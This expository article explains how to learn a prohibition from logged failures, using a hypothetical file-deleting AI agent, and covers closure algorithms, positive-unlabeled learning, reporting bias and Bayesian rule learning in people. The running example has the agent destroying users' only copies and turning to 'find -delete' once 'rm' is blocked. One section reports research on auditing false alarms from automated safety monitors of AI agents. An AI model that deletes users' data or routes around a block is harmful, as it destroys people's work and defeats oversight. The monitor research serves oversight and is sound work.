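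For a log of five failures, this formula guarantees nothing. A different argument bounds the average share of failures missed. A new failure falls outside the learned rectangle only if it is farther left, right, up or down than all the logged ones. With m failures logged, each of the m + 1 failures, counting the new one, is equally likely to be the newest. At most four of them can be farther out than all the others in one of these directions, so the chance of a miss is at most 4/(m + 1). This limit is two in three after five failures and 5% after 79. Chan's bound requires 272 more failures, partly because it provides 95% confidence and partly because there is some slack in the proof.

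The four in this formula is the VC dimension of rectangles, and the argument extends to every *intersection-closed* family. For any two rules in such a family, some rule in the family forbids exactly what both forbid, just as the overlap of two overlapping rectangles is a rectangle. If the VC dimension is v, any log contains a set of at most v failures that determines the whole closure, as Hanneke explains. A new failure can be a miss only if it would belong to that set once added to the log, so the average share of misses is at most v/(m + 1). For confidence 1 − d, the closure algorithm needs a number of failures proportional to (v + ln(1/d))/e. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proved this for every intersection-closed family and showed that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

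### The half-plane

Many simple classifiers add up weighted measurements and compare the total with a threshold. If the file agent's rule had this form, the boundary on the chart would be a straight line, and the forbidden region would be the half-plane on one side of it. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, one less than rectangles, so they are no harder to learn when the examples include both allowed and forbidden behavior.

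They are much harder to learn from failures alone. The closure of a log is now its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the points. A new failure is a miss only if it would be a new corner of the hull, and nothing limits how many corners a hull can have. If failures land evenly across a square, the hull of about 350 of them has around 15 corners on average, so it misses about 4% of new failures. But if all the failures lie on a circle, every one of them is a corner. If the source produces a million different points on that circle, a log of 351 failures protects at most 351 of them.

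Allowing the learner some false alarms does not solve this problem. For any point on the circle that isn't in the log, some half-plane contains every other point but not that one. That half-plane could be the true forbidden region, and the excluded point could be a routine deletion that makes up half of everything the agent does. The log would look the same, because it never includes permitted cases. To avoid false alarms on half the agent's work, the learner has to permit that point. The same reasoning applies to every other point missing from the log, so the learner has to permit nearly all of them. If the true region contains the whole circle, the learner then misses nearly every failure. A longer log doesn't help, because for any length there could be a circle with far more points.

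In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) summarize older theorems on learning from positive examples alone as showing that almost no interesting family is learnable this way. That summary describes the worst case, and a developer whose failures are spread as evenly as those in the square may do well with the convex hull. Lee et al. also show that every family of finite VC dimension becomes learnable if the learner also gets unlabeled cases from a suitable source.

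### Counting possible exceptions

Failures alone suffice, for every rule and distribution, if and only if the family of rules, together with all finite intersections of those rules, has finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues trace this theorem to a 1989 thesis by Mihaly Gereb-Graus and note that it has since become a textbook exercise. Rectangles meet the condition because intersecting them gives only rectangles, so the VC dimension stays at 4. Half-planes do not, because intersecting them gives polygons with any number of sides. Given any finite set of points on a circle, there is a polygon that includes any chosen subset and excludes the rest, so the VC dimension is infinite.

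Hanneke found a way to calculate this number, the VC dimension of the larger family, without working out the intersections. It equals the size of the largest set of cases such that one rule forbids all of them and, for each case in the set, another rule permits that case but forbids the rest. Any case in such a set could therefore turn out to be the only exception. The size of the largest such set is called the 1-centered star number.

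*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest family that fails this test. One rule in the family forbids every case in an infinite set, and for each case there is another rule that forbids everything except that case. No rule permits two cases, so the VC dimension is 1, the same as for the age cutoffs. Yet no number of failures is enough, because any case not yet seen could be the exception. The family also fails Angluin's telltale condition, because an exception remains possible after any finite log of failures.

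Two ordinary kinds of prohibition also differ greatly under this test. With the 20 yes-or-no conditions from earlier, k is 20 if a deletion is forbidden when *all* of certain conditions hold. But k is much larger if a deletion is forbidden when *any* of certain conditions holds, for instance when the file is the only copy, belongs to someone else or is under a legal hold. There are 184,756 combinations in which exactly ten of the 20 conditions hold. For each one, the rule that lists the other ten conditions permits it but forbids all the rest, because any different combination of ten includes at least one condition on that list. The rule that lists all 20 forbids every combination. So k is at least 184,756, and a guarantee for every distribution would require a log of at least that order of magnitude.

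A developer could greatly reduce the number of failures needed by recording why each deletion was wrong. The learner can then run the closure algorithm separately on the failures that broke the rule about legal holds, and 338 of them are enough. It does the same for each other reason and forbids anything that at least one of the results forbids.

### When the answer has to be a rule from the family

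The closure algorithm may output a rule outside the family, such as a polygon when every candidate is a half-plane. This is a problem if the filter that enforces the rule accepts only half-planes, or if people need to read the rule in a standard form. Learning theorists call a learner *proper* if it always outputs a rule from the family. Ben-David and colleagues show that requiring a proper learner changes which families are learnable from failures alone, although it doesn't in ordinary PAC learning.

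The paper's smallest example, translated to folders, has two possible rules: either A and B are protected, or A and C are. If the log contains only failures in A, the closure is A alone, which is a safe answer but neither rule. A proper learner has to add B or C. The agent might do half its deletions in the added folder, where they're permitted, and the learner couldn't work out which folder to add from any number of further failures in A.

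With more rules to choose from, a learner can sometimes succeed by guessing at random. Suppose the rule protects A alone, B alone, or both A and B plus one more folder from an infinite supply. The log contains many failures in both A and B but none in the extra folder, because the agent rarely or never deletes anything there. The learner protects A, B and one folder picked at random from N others. Each permitted folder then has at most a 1/N chance of being blocked by mistake, so the expected rate of false alarms is at most 1/N. This example refuted a conjecture Balas Natarajan made in 1987, which implied that a proper learner could succeed only if the closure of every log was itself a rule in the family.

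Ben-David and colleagues generalized the trick into a condition called *uniform exterior separability*. For any tolerance, however small, there must be a list of rules that all fit the log, with each case outside the closure forbidden by no more than that fraction of the rules. The length of the list may depend on the tolerance but not on the log. A family is properly learnable from failures alone exactly when it meets this condition and has finite VC dimension. The learner picks a rule from the list at random and needs as many failures as ordinary PAC learning needs examples, up to logarithmic factors.

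The learner needs very little randomness. In the folder example, it can use the number of failures in A instead of a coin flip to choose the extra folder. But for some families, only random proper learners succeed. For others, a deterministic learner can succeed, but only if it sometimes outputs a rule that permits a failure in its own log. There are even families of VC dimension 1 where a proper learner's average error always shrinks to zero, but nobody could say in advance how many failures it needs, even if they knew the true rule.

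*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a family of VC dimension 2 for which a randomized proper learner provably exists, but the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a deterministic one does. This can happen only with an extremely large infinite set of cases, not with a countable one such as the set of all possible computer files.

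### Asking about chosen cases

Valiant's 1984 paper usually gets the credit for PAC learning, but the model it proposed is closer to the situation of a developer with a log of failures. Hanneke and colleagues point out that Valiant's learner sees only positive examples and must never raise a false alarm, but can ask whether any case it chooses belongs to the target. They show that these questions make half-planes learnable.

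The method starts from the convex hull of the log. The learner picks a corner of the hull, extends the two edges that meet there, and adds a third line on the far side to form a triangle that contains every logged failure. It then queries the triangle's three corners. If all three are forbidden, so is everything between them, because a half-plane that contains three points contains the whole triangle. Otherwise the learner tries another corner of the hull. One is certain to work, because at the hull corner nearest the true boundary, both edges lead away from the boundary. The result is a triangle however many corners the hull has, and triangles have a small VC dimension, so one that contains a few hundred or a few thousand failures will miss few new ones.

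With p measurements instead of two, the number of failures needed grows roughly as p² and the number of questions roughly as p³. Greater accuracy requires many more failures but few extra questions. Questions usually make learning faster without changing which families are learnable, but Hanneke and colleagues describe their result as a rare exception.

Questions help even more with the prohibition that applies when any of certain conditions holds. The learner can ask about a deletion for which only the first condition holds, then one for which only the second holds, and so on, and it will know the exact rule after twenty answers.

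Asking questions doesn't always help. If any single case could be the only one permitted, each answer of "forbidden" rules out just that case, and the learner has to check them one at a time. Hanneke and colleagues show that this happens with weighted sums of yes-or-no conditions. For every combination of answers, some choice of weights and threshold forbids everything except that combination, and 20 conditions give more than a million combinations. The method for half-planes avoids this problem because the learner can ask about points anywhere on the chart. That may not be possible in practice, since a corner of the triangle could correspond to a file with a negative size, and no user could say whether deleting it would be wrong.

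### What the numbers take for granted

The guarantee of no false alarms depends on the true rule being in the family. Suppose users object to losing files they opened this week and files nobody has opened for ten years, but don't mind losing anything in between. The forbidden region is then two separate patches. The smallest rectangle around the failures covers both patches and the gap between them, so the agent refuses many harmless deletions. More failures can only enlarge the rectangle, and the mistake can't be detected from the log. Wrongly logging even one permitted deletion as a failure can have a similar effect.

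The natural fix is to let the family include pairs of rectangles, but then failures alone are no longer enough. If any number of cases are ordered by age, one pair of age ranges covers them all, and for each case another pair covers all the others but leaves a gap at that case. Any of the cases could be the exception, so k is infinite. A developer who relies on failures alone has to assume that the forbidden region has no gaps, because they can't tell from the log whether it does.

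The bounds also assume that logged and future failures are drawn independently from the same source. Fifty reports of the same faulty script provide much less evidence than 50 separate failures. The tolerance e applies to failures as a whole, so a rule that misses 5% of them might miss every failure of some rare and serious kind. A developer needs a log of 299 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a kind that makes up 1% of failures.

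Training or blocking the agent can change the kinds of failures it produces. An agent that can no longer use `rm` may turn to `find -delete`, which might be almost absent from the log. The figure of 351 failures applies to cases like those the agent produced before the change, so it may not hold afterward.

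## Learning from known failures and unlabeled records

A developer with a list of confirmed failures usually has the log they came from. Suppose the file agent has made a million deletions and 1% of them, or 10,000, were forbidden. Users noticed and reported one in five, so the developer has 2,000 known failures and 998,000 records that nobody has judged. Learning from positive and unlabeled data, or PU learning, is designed for this mixture. The unjudged records provide evidence that isn't in the list of known failures. For example, a kind of deletion that makes up a tenth of the log but never appears among the known failures is probably fine.

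The easy way to use the log is to label every unjudged record as permitted and train an ordinary classifier. Only 0.8% of those labels are wrong, but the wrong ones cover 80% of all the failures. Suppose the agent erased the only copy of a user's document 1,000 times. All of these deletions were forbidden, but the training data label only 200 of them forbidden and label the 800 that nobody noticed permitted. A classifier that fits the data well estimates a 20% chance that such a deletion is forbidden, so with the usual cutoff of 50%, it classifies them all as permitted.

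### Dividing by the chance of detection

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that a simple correction fixes this if every failure has the same chance c of being found. Call a record flagged if someone has reported it as a failure, and let x stand for everything the log says about the record. Nobody flags permitted deletions, so a flagged record must be both forbidden and found:

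p(flagged | x) = p(forbidden | x) × c

Dividing by c gives the probability the developer wants:

p(forbidden | x) = p(flagged | x) / c

The classifier trained on flagged and unflagged records estimates p(flagged | x), or its flag score. In the example c is 0.2, so a deletion with a flag score of 0.12 has a 0.12/0.2 = 60% chance of being forbidden. The right cutoff for the flag score is 0.1 instead of 0.5. A developer who only wants to rank records for review doesn't need this correction, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

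Elkan and Noto also use the result to retrain the classifier. Of 100 deletions with a flag score of 0.12, 60 are forbidden and 12 are flagged, which leaves 48 forbidden deletions among the 88 unflagged ones. An unflagged deletion with this score therefore has a 55% chance of being forbidden. They add it to the training data twice, once as forbidden with a weight of 0.55 and once as permitted with a weight of 0.45.

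On a database of proteins, a classifier trained on complete labels was right 96.0% of the time, the weighting method 95.7% and simple division 95.0%. These results are good, but the test was much easier than learning from a log in which users find one failure in five, because about 88% of the relevant proteins were already known.

### Measuring false alarms without permitted examples

A second approach estimates a rule's error rate directly. Let π be the share of all records that are forbidden, which is 1% here. A rule's overall error rate is

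π × (missed-failure rate) + (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate)

The known failures give an estimate of the missed-failure rate. The false-alarm rate seems to require permitted examples, but the developer can work it out by subtraction. Everything the rule blocks is either a failure it caught or a false alarm, so

(1 − π) × (false-alarm rate) = (share of the log blocked) − π × (share of failures caught)

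Suppose a rule blocks 1.2% of the log and catches 90% of the known failures. The failures it catches make up 0.9% of the log, so the other 0.3% must be false alarms. It misses failures amounting to another 0.1%, for a total error rate of 0.4%. Nobody had to judge a single permitted deletion. (Some methods for learning from demonstrations of mixed quality subtract the unwanted part in a similar way.)

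The log in this calculation must include the flagged records. If the developer removes them first, failures make up only 0.8% of what remains, and the formula subtracts too much. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that published comparisons had usually overlooked this, which put methods based on the subtraction at a disadvantage.

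For rare failures, unjudged records can be nearly as useful as permitted examples. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a theoretical condition under which PU learning is likely to beat ordinary learning:

π/√(known failures) + 1/√(unjudged records) < (1 − π)/√(permitted examples)

With 2,000 known failures and a million unjudged records, the condition holds until the developer has about 650,000 permitted examples. This is less surprising given that 99% of the unjudged records are permitted. The comparison is also based on overall error, which is a poor measure of missed failures when failures are this rare.

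### When memorizing looks better than being right

The estimate is right on average for any rule fixed in advance, but it can be badly wrong for a rule fitted to the same records during training. For example, the memorizing learner blocks exactly the 2,000 known failures. It blocks 0.2% of the log and catches 100% of the known failures, so the formula puts its false alarms at 0.2% − 1% = −0.8% of the log. Its estimated missed-failure rate is zero, so its total estimated error is also −0.8%. Its real error on this log is 0.8%, because it misses the other 8,000 failures.

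A perfect rule would block 1% of the log, catch everything and have an estimated error of zero. Training that minimizes the estimate would therefore produce the memorizing learner rather than the perfect rule. A large neural network can easily pick out 2,000 individual records, though a simple model may be unable to.

A false-alarm rate can't be negative, so Kiryo and colleagues replace the estimate with zero whenever the subtraction gives a negative number. The memorizing learner then ties with the perfect rule at zero instead of beating it. When the false-alarm term falls too far below zero on a batch of records, their training algorithm also adjusts the model in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorizing. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

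They illustrated the problem by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With the uncorrected estimate, the error on the training data went negative while the error on new digits got worse. The corrected version ended with a lower error on new digits than either the uncorrected version or an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. Because half the digits were even, this experiment doesn't show how well the correction works when only one record in a hundred belongs to the class of interest.

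Later methods have not clearly replaced these. Wang and colleagues found that no algorithm did best on every dataset and measure, and that some early, simple ones performed well. They also noted that many methods are tuned using labeled negative examples, which the developer doesn't have. The developer can instead check how often a model ranks a known failure above a randomly chosen unjudged record. If every failure is equally likely to be found, the model that does better on this check is also, on average, better at ranking failures above permitted behavior.

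### The missing number

Both approaches need a number that the developer doesn't have. The first needs c, the share of failures that users flag, and the second needs π, the share of the log that consists of failures. Either one gives the other, because c × π is the share of the log that users have flagged, 0.2%. But with 2,000 flags, the log could contain 2,000 failures, all of them flagged, or 10,000, a fifth of them flagged.

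The log does set an upper limit on the number of failures. If one kind of deletion has a flag score of 0.2, c must be at least 0.2, because a lower c would give that kind more than a 100% chance of being forbidden. So there can be at most 10,000 failures. Every number from 2,000 to 10,000 fits the log equally well, however many records the log contains.

A method has to add an assumption to get a single answer. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lists several, all of which lead to the largest number of failures the data allow. One is that some recognizable kind of record is always forbidden, so the flag score for that kind is c. Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate of c, the average flag score of the known failures, needs the stricter assumption that every kind of record is either always forbidden or always permitted.

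These assumptions fail if the log leaves out a relevant fact. Suppose it doesn't record whether a backup existed, so even the most suspicious kind of deletion is forbidden only 60% of the time. The highest flag score is then 0.12. A developer who mistakes this for c will estimate that there were 16,700 failures instead of 10,000, and will treat deletions with a 60% chance of being forbidden as certain failures. The corrected classifier will block anything with more than a 30% chance of being forbidden, although the developer intended a threshold of 50%.

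The developer can avoid the assumption by having people judge a small random sample of unflagged records. In a sample of 1,000, they will find about eight failures, which puts the share of failures among the unflagged records between 0.35% and 1.6%. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on what users reported.

How much the missing number matters depends on whether the learner's family of rules contains a perfect one. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove that if the family might not contain a perfect rule and the learner doesn't know π, no method can guarantee an error below (1 − π)/π times that of the best rule available, assuming failures are the minority. For π = 1%, that factor is 99. The proof uses a log in which every deletion looks the same, and either 1% or 99% of the deletions are forbidden. The known failures look like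 all the other records in both cases, so the learner can't tell which is true. Whether it blocks or permits these deletions, it will be wrong 99% of the time in one of the two cases, while the best rule for that case is wrong 1% of the time.

### Blatant failures get reported first

Failures usually differ in their chance of being found, though it is convenient to assume they don't. Bekker and colleagues point out that known positives are often the ones that are easier to find. A medical record lists a disease only if the patient went to a doctor, which depends on how bad the symptoms were and on the patient's circumstances. Similarly, users will report a lost thesis much sooner than a lost settings file they won't need until next year.

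Suppose the 10,000 failures consist of 2,000 blatant ones and 8,000 quiet ones:

| | Blatant | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the log | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that a user reports one | 80% | 5% |
| Known failures | 1,600 | 400 |
| Failures each known one stands for | 1.25 | 20 |

Users still find one failure in five, but blatant failures now make up 80% of known failures and only 20% of all failures. Even if all these kinds of deletion are always forbidden, the average flag score of the known failures is 0.65. A developer who uses that average as c will conclude that there were only about 3,100 failures and users caught most of them.

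Knowing the true average reporting rate of 0.2 doesn't solve the problem. A quiet deletion that is always forbidden has a flag score of 0.05, so the learner estimates a 25% chance that it is forbidden (0.05/0.2) and permits it. Suppose also that users asked for most deletions of photo folders and only 15% were forbidden. If users report 80% of the forbidden ones, the flag score is 0.12, so the learner estimates a 60% chance that each deletion is forbidden (0.12/0.2) and blocks them all. The learner's boundary has shifted from what is forbidden toward what people complain about. Testing on known failures hides this mistake, because a learner that catches every blatant failure and no quiet ones catches 80% of known failures but only 20% of all failures.

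### Correcting for who reports what

The standard remedy replaces the constant c with a *propensity score* e(x), the chance that someone reports a forbidden record with features x. The flag score is then e(x) × p(forbidden | x). *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) shows that each kind of failure's share of the known failures is e(x)/c times its share of all failures. In the table, this factor is 4 for blatant failures and 1/4 for quiet ones.

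If the developer knows the propensity scores, e(x), Bekker and colleagues' method removes the bias. It weights each known failure by 1/e(x), so the 400 quiet ones count as 8,000 and the 1,600 blatant ones as 2,000. The undetected failures are still in the training data as permitted records, so the method cancels them by adding a copy of each known failure, labeled permitted, with a negative weight of 1 − 1/e(x). For quiet failures that weight is −19, so the 400 copies cancel 400 × 19 = 7,600 records, which is the number of quiet failures that nobody reported.

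The drawback is that a few reports now carry a lot of weight. Each mislabeled quiet failure counts as 20 mistakes. If the developer thinks users report 10% of quiet failures when they report only 5%, the calculation misses half of those failures. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of failure that nobody reports.

In practice the developer also has to estimate the propensity scores, which is impossible without some limit on how they vary. A kind of deletion with few flags could be mostly harmless, or it could be harmful and hard to notice. Bekker and colleagues assume that the chance of a report depends on only some of the recorded features, which might include the type of file but not who created it. The developer can then divide the log by file type and treat detection as random within each group, although each group still needs one of the assumptions that determine c. Their practical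 method estimates the propensity scores and the classifier together, alternating between estimating which unflagged records are failures and updating the two models to fit those estimates. It improved on classifiers that assumed random detection.

Some other methods assume only that records more likely to be forbidden are also more likely to have a flag, which would keep the ranking correct. The example breaks this assumption, since photo deletions score higher than quiet deletions that are always forbidden. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* adjusts the classifier's cutoff instead of estimating propensity scores, and makes a new assumption about how labels arise. All these methods can use only what the log records. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) concludes that modeling the data becomes impossible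 if reporting depends on something the log leaves out, such as whether the user opened the folder again that week.

Some of the missing information may be easy to collect. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both healthy and sick patients but store only the positive results. A company does the same thing if it investigates complaints but files only the confirmed failures. If it also kept the unfounded complaints, it would have examples of permitted behavior, many of which would resemble failures.

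### How many records are enough

Unlabeled records greatly expand what a learner can learn from failures. If some rule in the family is perfect and detection is random, every family of finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes, which can't be learned from failures alone. The method picks the rule that forbids the fewest records in the log while still forbidding every known failure. Mansouri and Ben-David trace it to a 2002 paper by Liu and colleagues. The method doesn't require the value of π, and for VC dimension v and tolerated error e, it needs roughly v/e known failures and v/e unlabeled records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

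Mansouri and Ben-David prove that for some families, no number of failures can replace the unlabeled records. One example is the family described earlier, in which any single case could be the only one permitted. Suppose the permitted case is a routine deletion that makes up a tenth of the agent's work. Failures alone can't reveal it, but it will appear about five times in 50 unlabeled records, so the rule that forbids the fewest of those records is the one that permits the deletion.

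The *claw number* measures this need. A family's claw number is the largest h for which there are arbitrarily large sets of cases where, for any h cases in the set, some rule in the family permits those h and forbids the rest. The learner needs at least about h/e unlabeled records, no matter how many failures it has. The claw number is at least 1 exactly when the family fails the earlier intersection test for learning from failures alone.

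Biased reporting does little damage in this setting. Let r be the smallest value, across all kinds of case that matter, of a kind's share of the known failures divided by its share of all failures. The number of known failures needed rises by a factor of about 1/r, while the number of unlabeled records stays the same. Quiet failures in the table make up 20% of the known failures and 80% of all failures, so r is 1/4 and the developer needs about four times as many known failures. The learner doesn't have to know r or any propensity score. It uses each known failure only to discard rules that would permit it, so each kind of failure has to appear among the known failures, but not in proportion to its share of all failures.

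This result requires the family to contain a perfect rule, which is impossible if the log omits relevant information, such as whether there were backups. Without a perfect rule, the sample sizes grow to about v/e², even when detection is random and the developer knows π. For e = 0.05, that is an increase from about 20v to 400v.

Failures borrowed from elsewhere are harder to use because a collection of public incidents may include situations that never arise in the developer's own log. Mansouri and Ben-David show that the number of examples needed can then grow exponentially with the number of measurements recorded for each case, even for a family of VC dimension 1. Their algorithm divides the space of cases into small boxes and discards every borrowed failure in a box that has no records from the developer's log.

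The log may also come from a source other than the current agent, such as last year's version. Lee and colleagues show that learning is still possible if the log satisfies a *smoothness* condition, which means that nothing common in real use can be too rare in the log. If half the log comes from the current agent and half from an unrelated product, anything that makes up 10% of real use makes up at least 5% of the log. Learning in this case takes at most about v/(e/2)² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

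Liu's method can fail on such a log. The unrelated product may have produced thousands of records in situations the agent never meets, and a rule can reduce the number of records it forbids by allowing those while blocking real work. Lee and colleagues therefore repeat the search about 1/e times. Each search uses only the log records from the area where the previous answer might be wrong, and the final system forbids only what all the answers forbid. This system may not belong to the original family of rules, and they show that no method restricted to that family can always succeed.

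### Uses on AI systems

The most detailed recent test on AI agents starts from known safe runs instead of known failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied automated monitors that raise an alarm when an agent's actions look unsafe. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. The goal was to find the false alarms so that people could review those first. The known examples in each setting were 40 runs that people had confirmed as safe, and the alarms were the unlabeled records.

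Selection bias is severe here, because the monitor had accepted all the known safe runs and rejected all the safe runs the researchers were trying to find. Of the 510 alarms, 239 were false. In the first 27 alarms on each method's list, where random choice would find about 13 false ones, the monitors' own scores found 12, Kiryo and colleagues' method found about 13, the best existing PU method found 17, and Yan and colleagues' method found about 23. Yan and colleagues' method shifts the known safe runs toward the boundary at which the monitor raises an alarm, and it reduces the penalty for treating a plausible false alarm as safe. These changes accounted for only about 2 of the 6 points it gained over a basic version on a 100-point ranking measure. The rest came from combining the rankings of several models and from comparing alarms with one another. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, Yan and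 colleagues' method found 94 false ones in the top 5%, compared with 66 for the best existing method.

Researchers have also used PU corrections to train language models. A finding may be present even when a radiologist's report doesn't mention it, so a model trained to prefer reports without it can learn to leave out real problems. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) creates pairs of reports that differ in whether they mention a finding, then subtracts the expected effect of radiologists' omissions from the preference loss. The correction assumes that radiologists omit findings at random and that the developer knows how common each finding is. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies PU learning to language models that judge other models' answers. It treats judgments that people have confirmed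 as known positives and searches the rest for ones that people would reject. People had checked only a small, selectively chosen part of the data, so the confirmed judgments may not be typical of the rest.

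## How people and Bayesian learners infer a rule from a few violations

People often settle on a rule after seeing someone break it once or twice. The guarantees for learning from failures alone require hundreds of failures, because they must hold for every rule in a family and every source of failures. People start with expectations about which rules are likely, and Bayesian models of learning describe how a few failures can then be enough.

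A Bayesian learner gives each candidate rule h a *prior*, p(h), which is the rule's probability before any failures come in. After seeing failures D, it multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, p(D | h), which is the probability of getting exactly those failures if h is the true rule. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / (sum of the same product over all candidates)

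Suppose each of n failures is an independent random draw from the forbidden set. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, write the likelihood of any rule that covers all the failures as

p(D | h) = (1 / size(h))^n

A rule that doesn't cover every observed failure has a likelihood of zero. Among the rules that do, the advantage of smaller rules over larger ones grows exponentially with the number of failures. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths called this the *size principle* in 2001.

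For example, a narrow rule might forbid 10 ways of deleting documents, while a broad rule forbids those 10 and 90 other ways of destroying data. The learner considers the two rules equally likely at first.

| Failures seen | Odds, narrow to broad | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One document deletion | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Two | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| Three | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
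| Any failure of another kind | 0 to 1 | 0% |

If the broad rule were true, only one failure in ten would be a document deletion, so the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 1,000. Like the closure algorithm, the Bayesian learner favors the narrowest rule that fits, but it shifts toward that rule gradually, and its prior can slow the shift. If it had initially considered the broad rule 1,000 times as likely as the narrow one, three document deletions would only have made the two equally likely.

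### Where the failures come from

This arithmetic works only if the failures are random draws from the forbidden set. Suppose a tester tries only document deletions and reports that each one is forbidden. Both rules predict those reports with certainty, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many reports there are. The odds also don't change if the tester picks a case at random from everything the agent does and gets a document deletion, because the chance of picking one doesn't depend on which rule is true.

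Most incident logs fall in between. Suppose users report 80% of the failures that involve documents and 5% of the rest, like the blatant and quiet failures in the earlier example. Even under the broad rule, 64% of reports would be about documents. Three reports about documents therefore raise the probability of the narrow rule only to 79%, but a learner that ignores the reporting bias will wrongly put it at 99.9%.

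Repeated reports of one faulty script mislead a learner even more. A learner that treats 50 of them as independent draws will favor the narrow rule by 10^50 to 1, though a single failure of another kind would then correct it completely. Because a learner infers a narrow prohibition from many similar failures, the variety of failures matters more than their number if a developer wants to teach a broad prohibition.

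Partington and colleagues cite Fei Xu and Tenenbaum's point that if every logically possible rule starts out equally likely, the size principle makes the most probable rule the one that forbids only the cases already seen. A learner that adopts this rule has only memorized its examples, like the memorizing learner discussed earlier, and only the prior can prevent this.

A learner can favor a broad rule without ruling out lists. There are about 75 million ways to choose five kinds of action from 100. Suppose the learner thinks "some list of five" is as likely as the broad rule, and divides that probability evenly among all the lists. After five different failures, the list of exactly those five makes the failures 3.2 million times as probable as the broad rule does. But the list started out 75 million times less probable, so the broad rule is still favored by about 24 to 1. If the next two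 failures both repeat kinds already seen, the repetition makes the list more probable by 17 to 1, and memorizing it becomes reasonable.

### Experiments on learning rules from violations

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle to explain why people distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A rule that forbids only doing something is narrower than one that also forbids allowing it. For example, *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains that the promises a person breaks are a subset of all broken promises, so a rule against breaking promises is narrower than a rule that also requires people to stop others from breaking theirs. If every violation a child hears about is something that somebody did, the size principle favors the narrower rule.

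Participants in these experiments learned a rule from examples in which someone's action caused an outcome. They applied it to new actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. *Learning social rules* (2016), a commentary on the paper, reports that participants counted omissions as violations only when the training examples included some. The file agent itself made all five deletions in its log. Someone who learned from that log in the same way would not conclude that the agent should stop another program from erasing the thesis.

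The size principle can't fully explain this result, because one violation was enough to produce it. If the broader rule covers twice as many cases, one violation only doubles the odds in favor of the narrower rule. The participants probably expected rules to be about actions before they saw any examples. Ayars and Nichols suggest in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) that people acquire this expectation from the rules they learn, most of which are about actions, though it could also be innate. They call such a belief about rules in general an *overhypothesis*.

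In one experiment, people who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome than people who had first learned three rules against producing one. Three such rules had more effect than one. In another experiment, examples of laws that punish accidents made people more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too. These results show that a few examples can shift people's prior expectations about rules, but they don't show that children acquire those expectations this way. They also suggest that the prohibitions a learner already has will affect what it learns from the next failure.

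Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly by varying the size of the narrow rule. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, most often from two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon wearers from one group were each described as breaking a rule. Nobody labeled any ribbon wearer as permitted, so participants learned only from failures. They judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too. In a second study, 120 children aged 5 to 8 did two versions of the task.

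| Violators' group, as a share of the island | Predicted to extend the rule to the other group | Adults who did | Children who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The prediction assumes that the narrow and broad rules start out equally likely. Adults and the older children changed their answers in the direction it predicts, but they extended the rule far more often than predicted. The 5- and 6-year-olds usually applied the rule to everyone, whatever the size of the group.

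Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias toward rules that apply to everyone, but that bias alone doesn't explain the adults' answers. If the adults' percentages are read as probabilities, they imply prior odds for the broad rule of about 240 to 1 when the violators' group is 20% of the island, 10 to 1 at 50%, and 2 to 1 at 80%. Partington and colleagues randomly assigned the adults to group sizes, so the adults' priors should not differ this much. Their answers are closer to the size principle's predictions after one violation (17%, 33% and 44% for the broad rule) than after four. They may have treated the four violations as little more than one piece of evidence, since all four came from the same video and participants weren't told that they were a random sample. Careless answers may also have reduced the differences between group sizes.

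The objection that prior bias explains the results is partly right, but group size changed the adults' answers, which a fixed prior can't explain. The direction of the bias also varied. People took a narrow view of whether a rule covers omissions and a broad view of whom it applies to.

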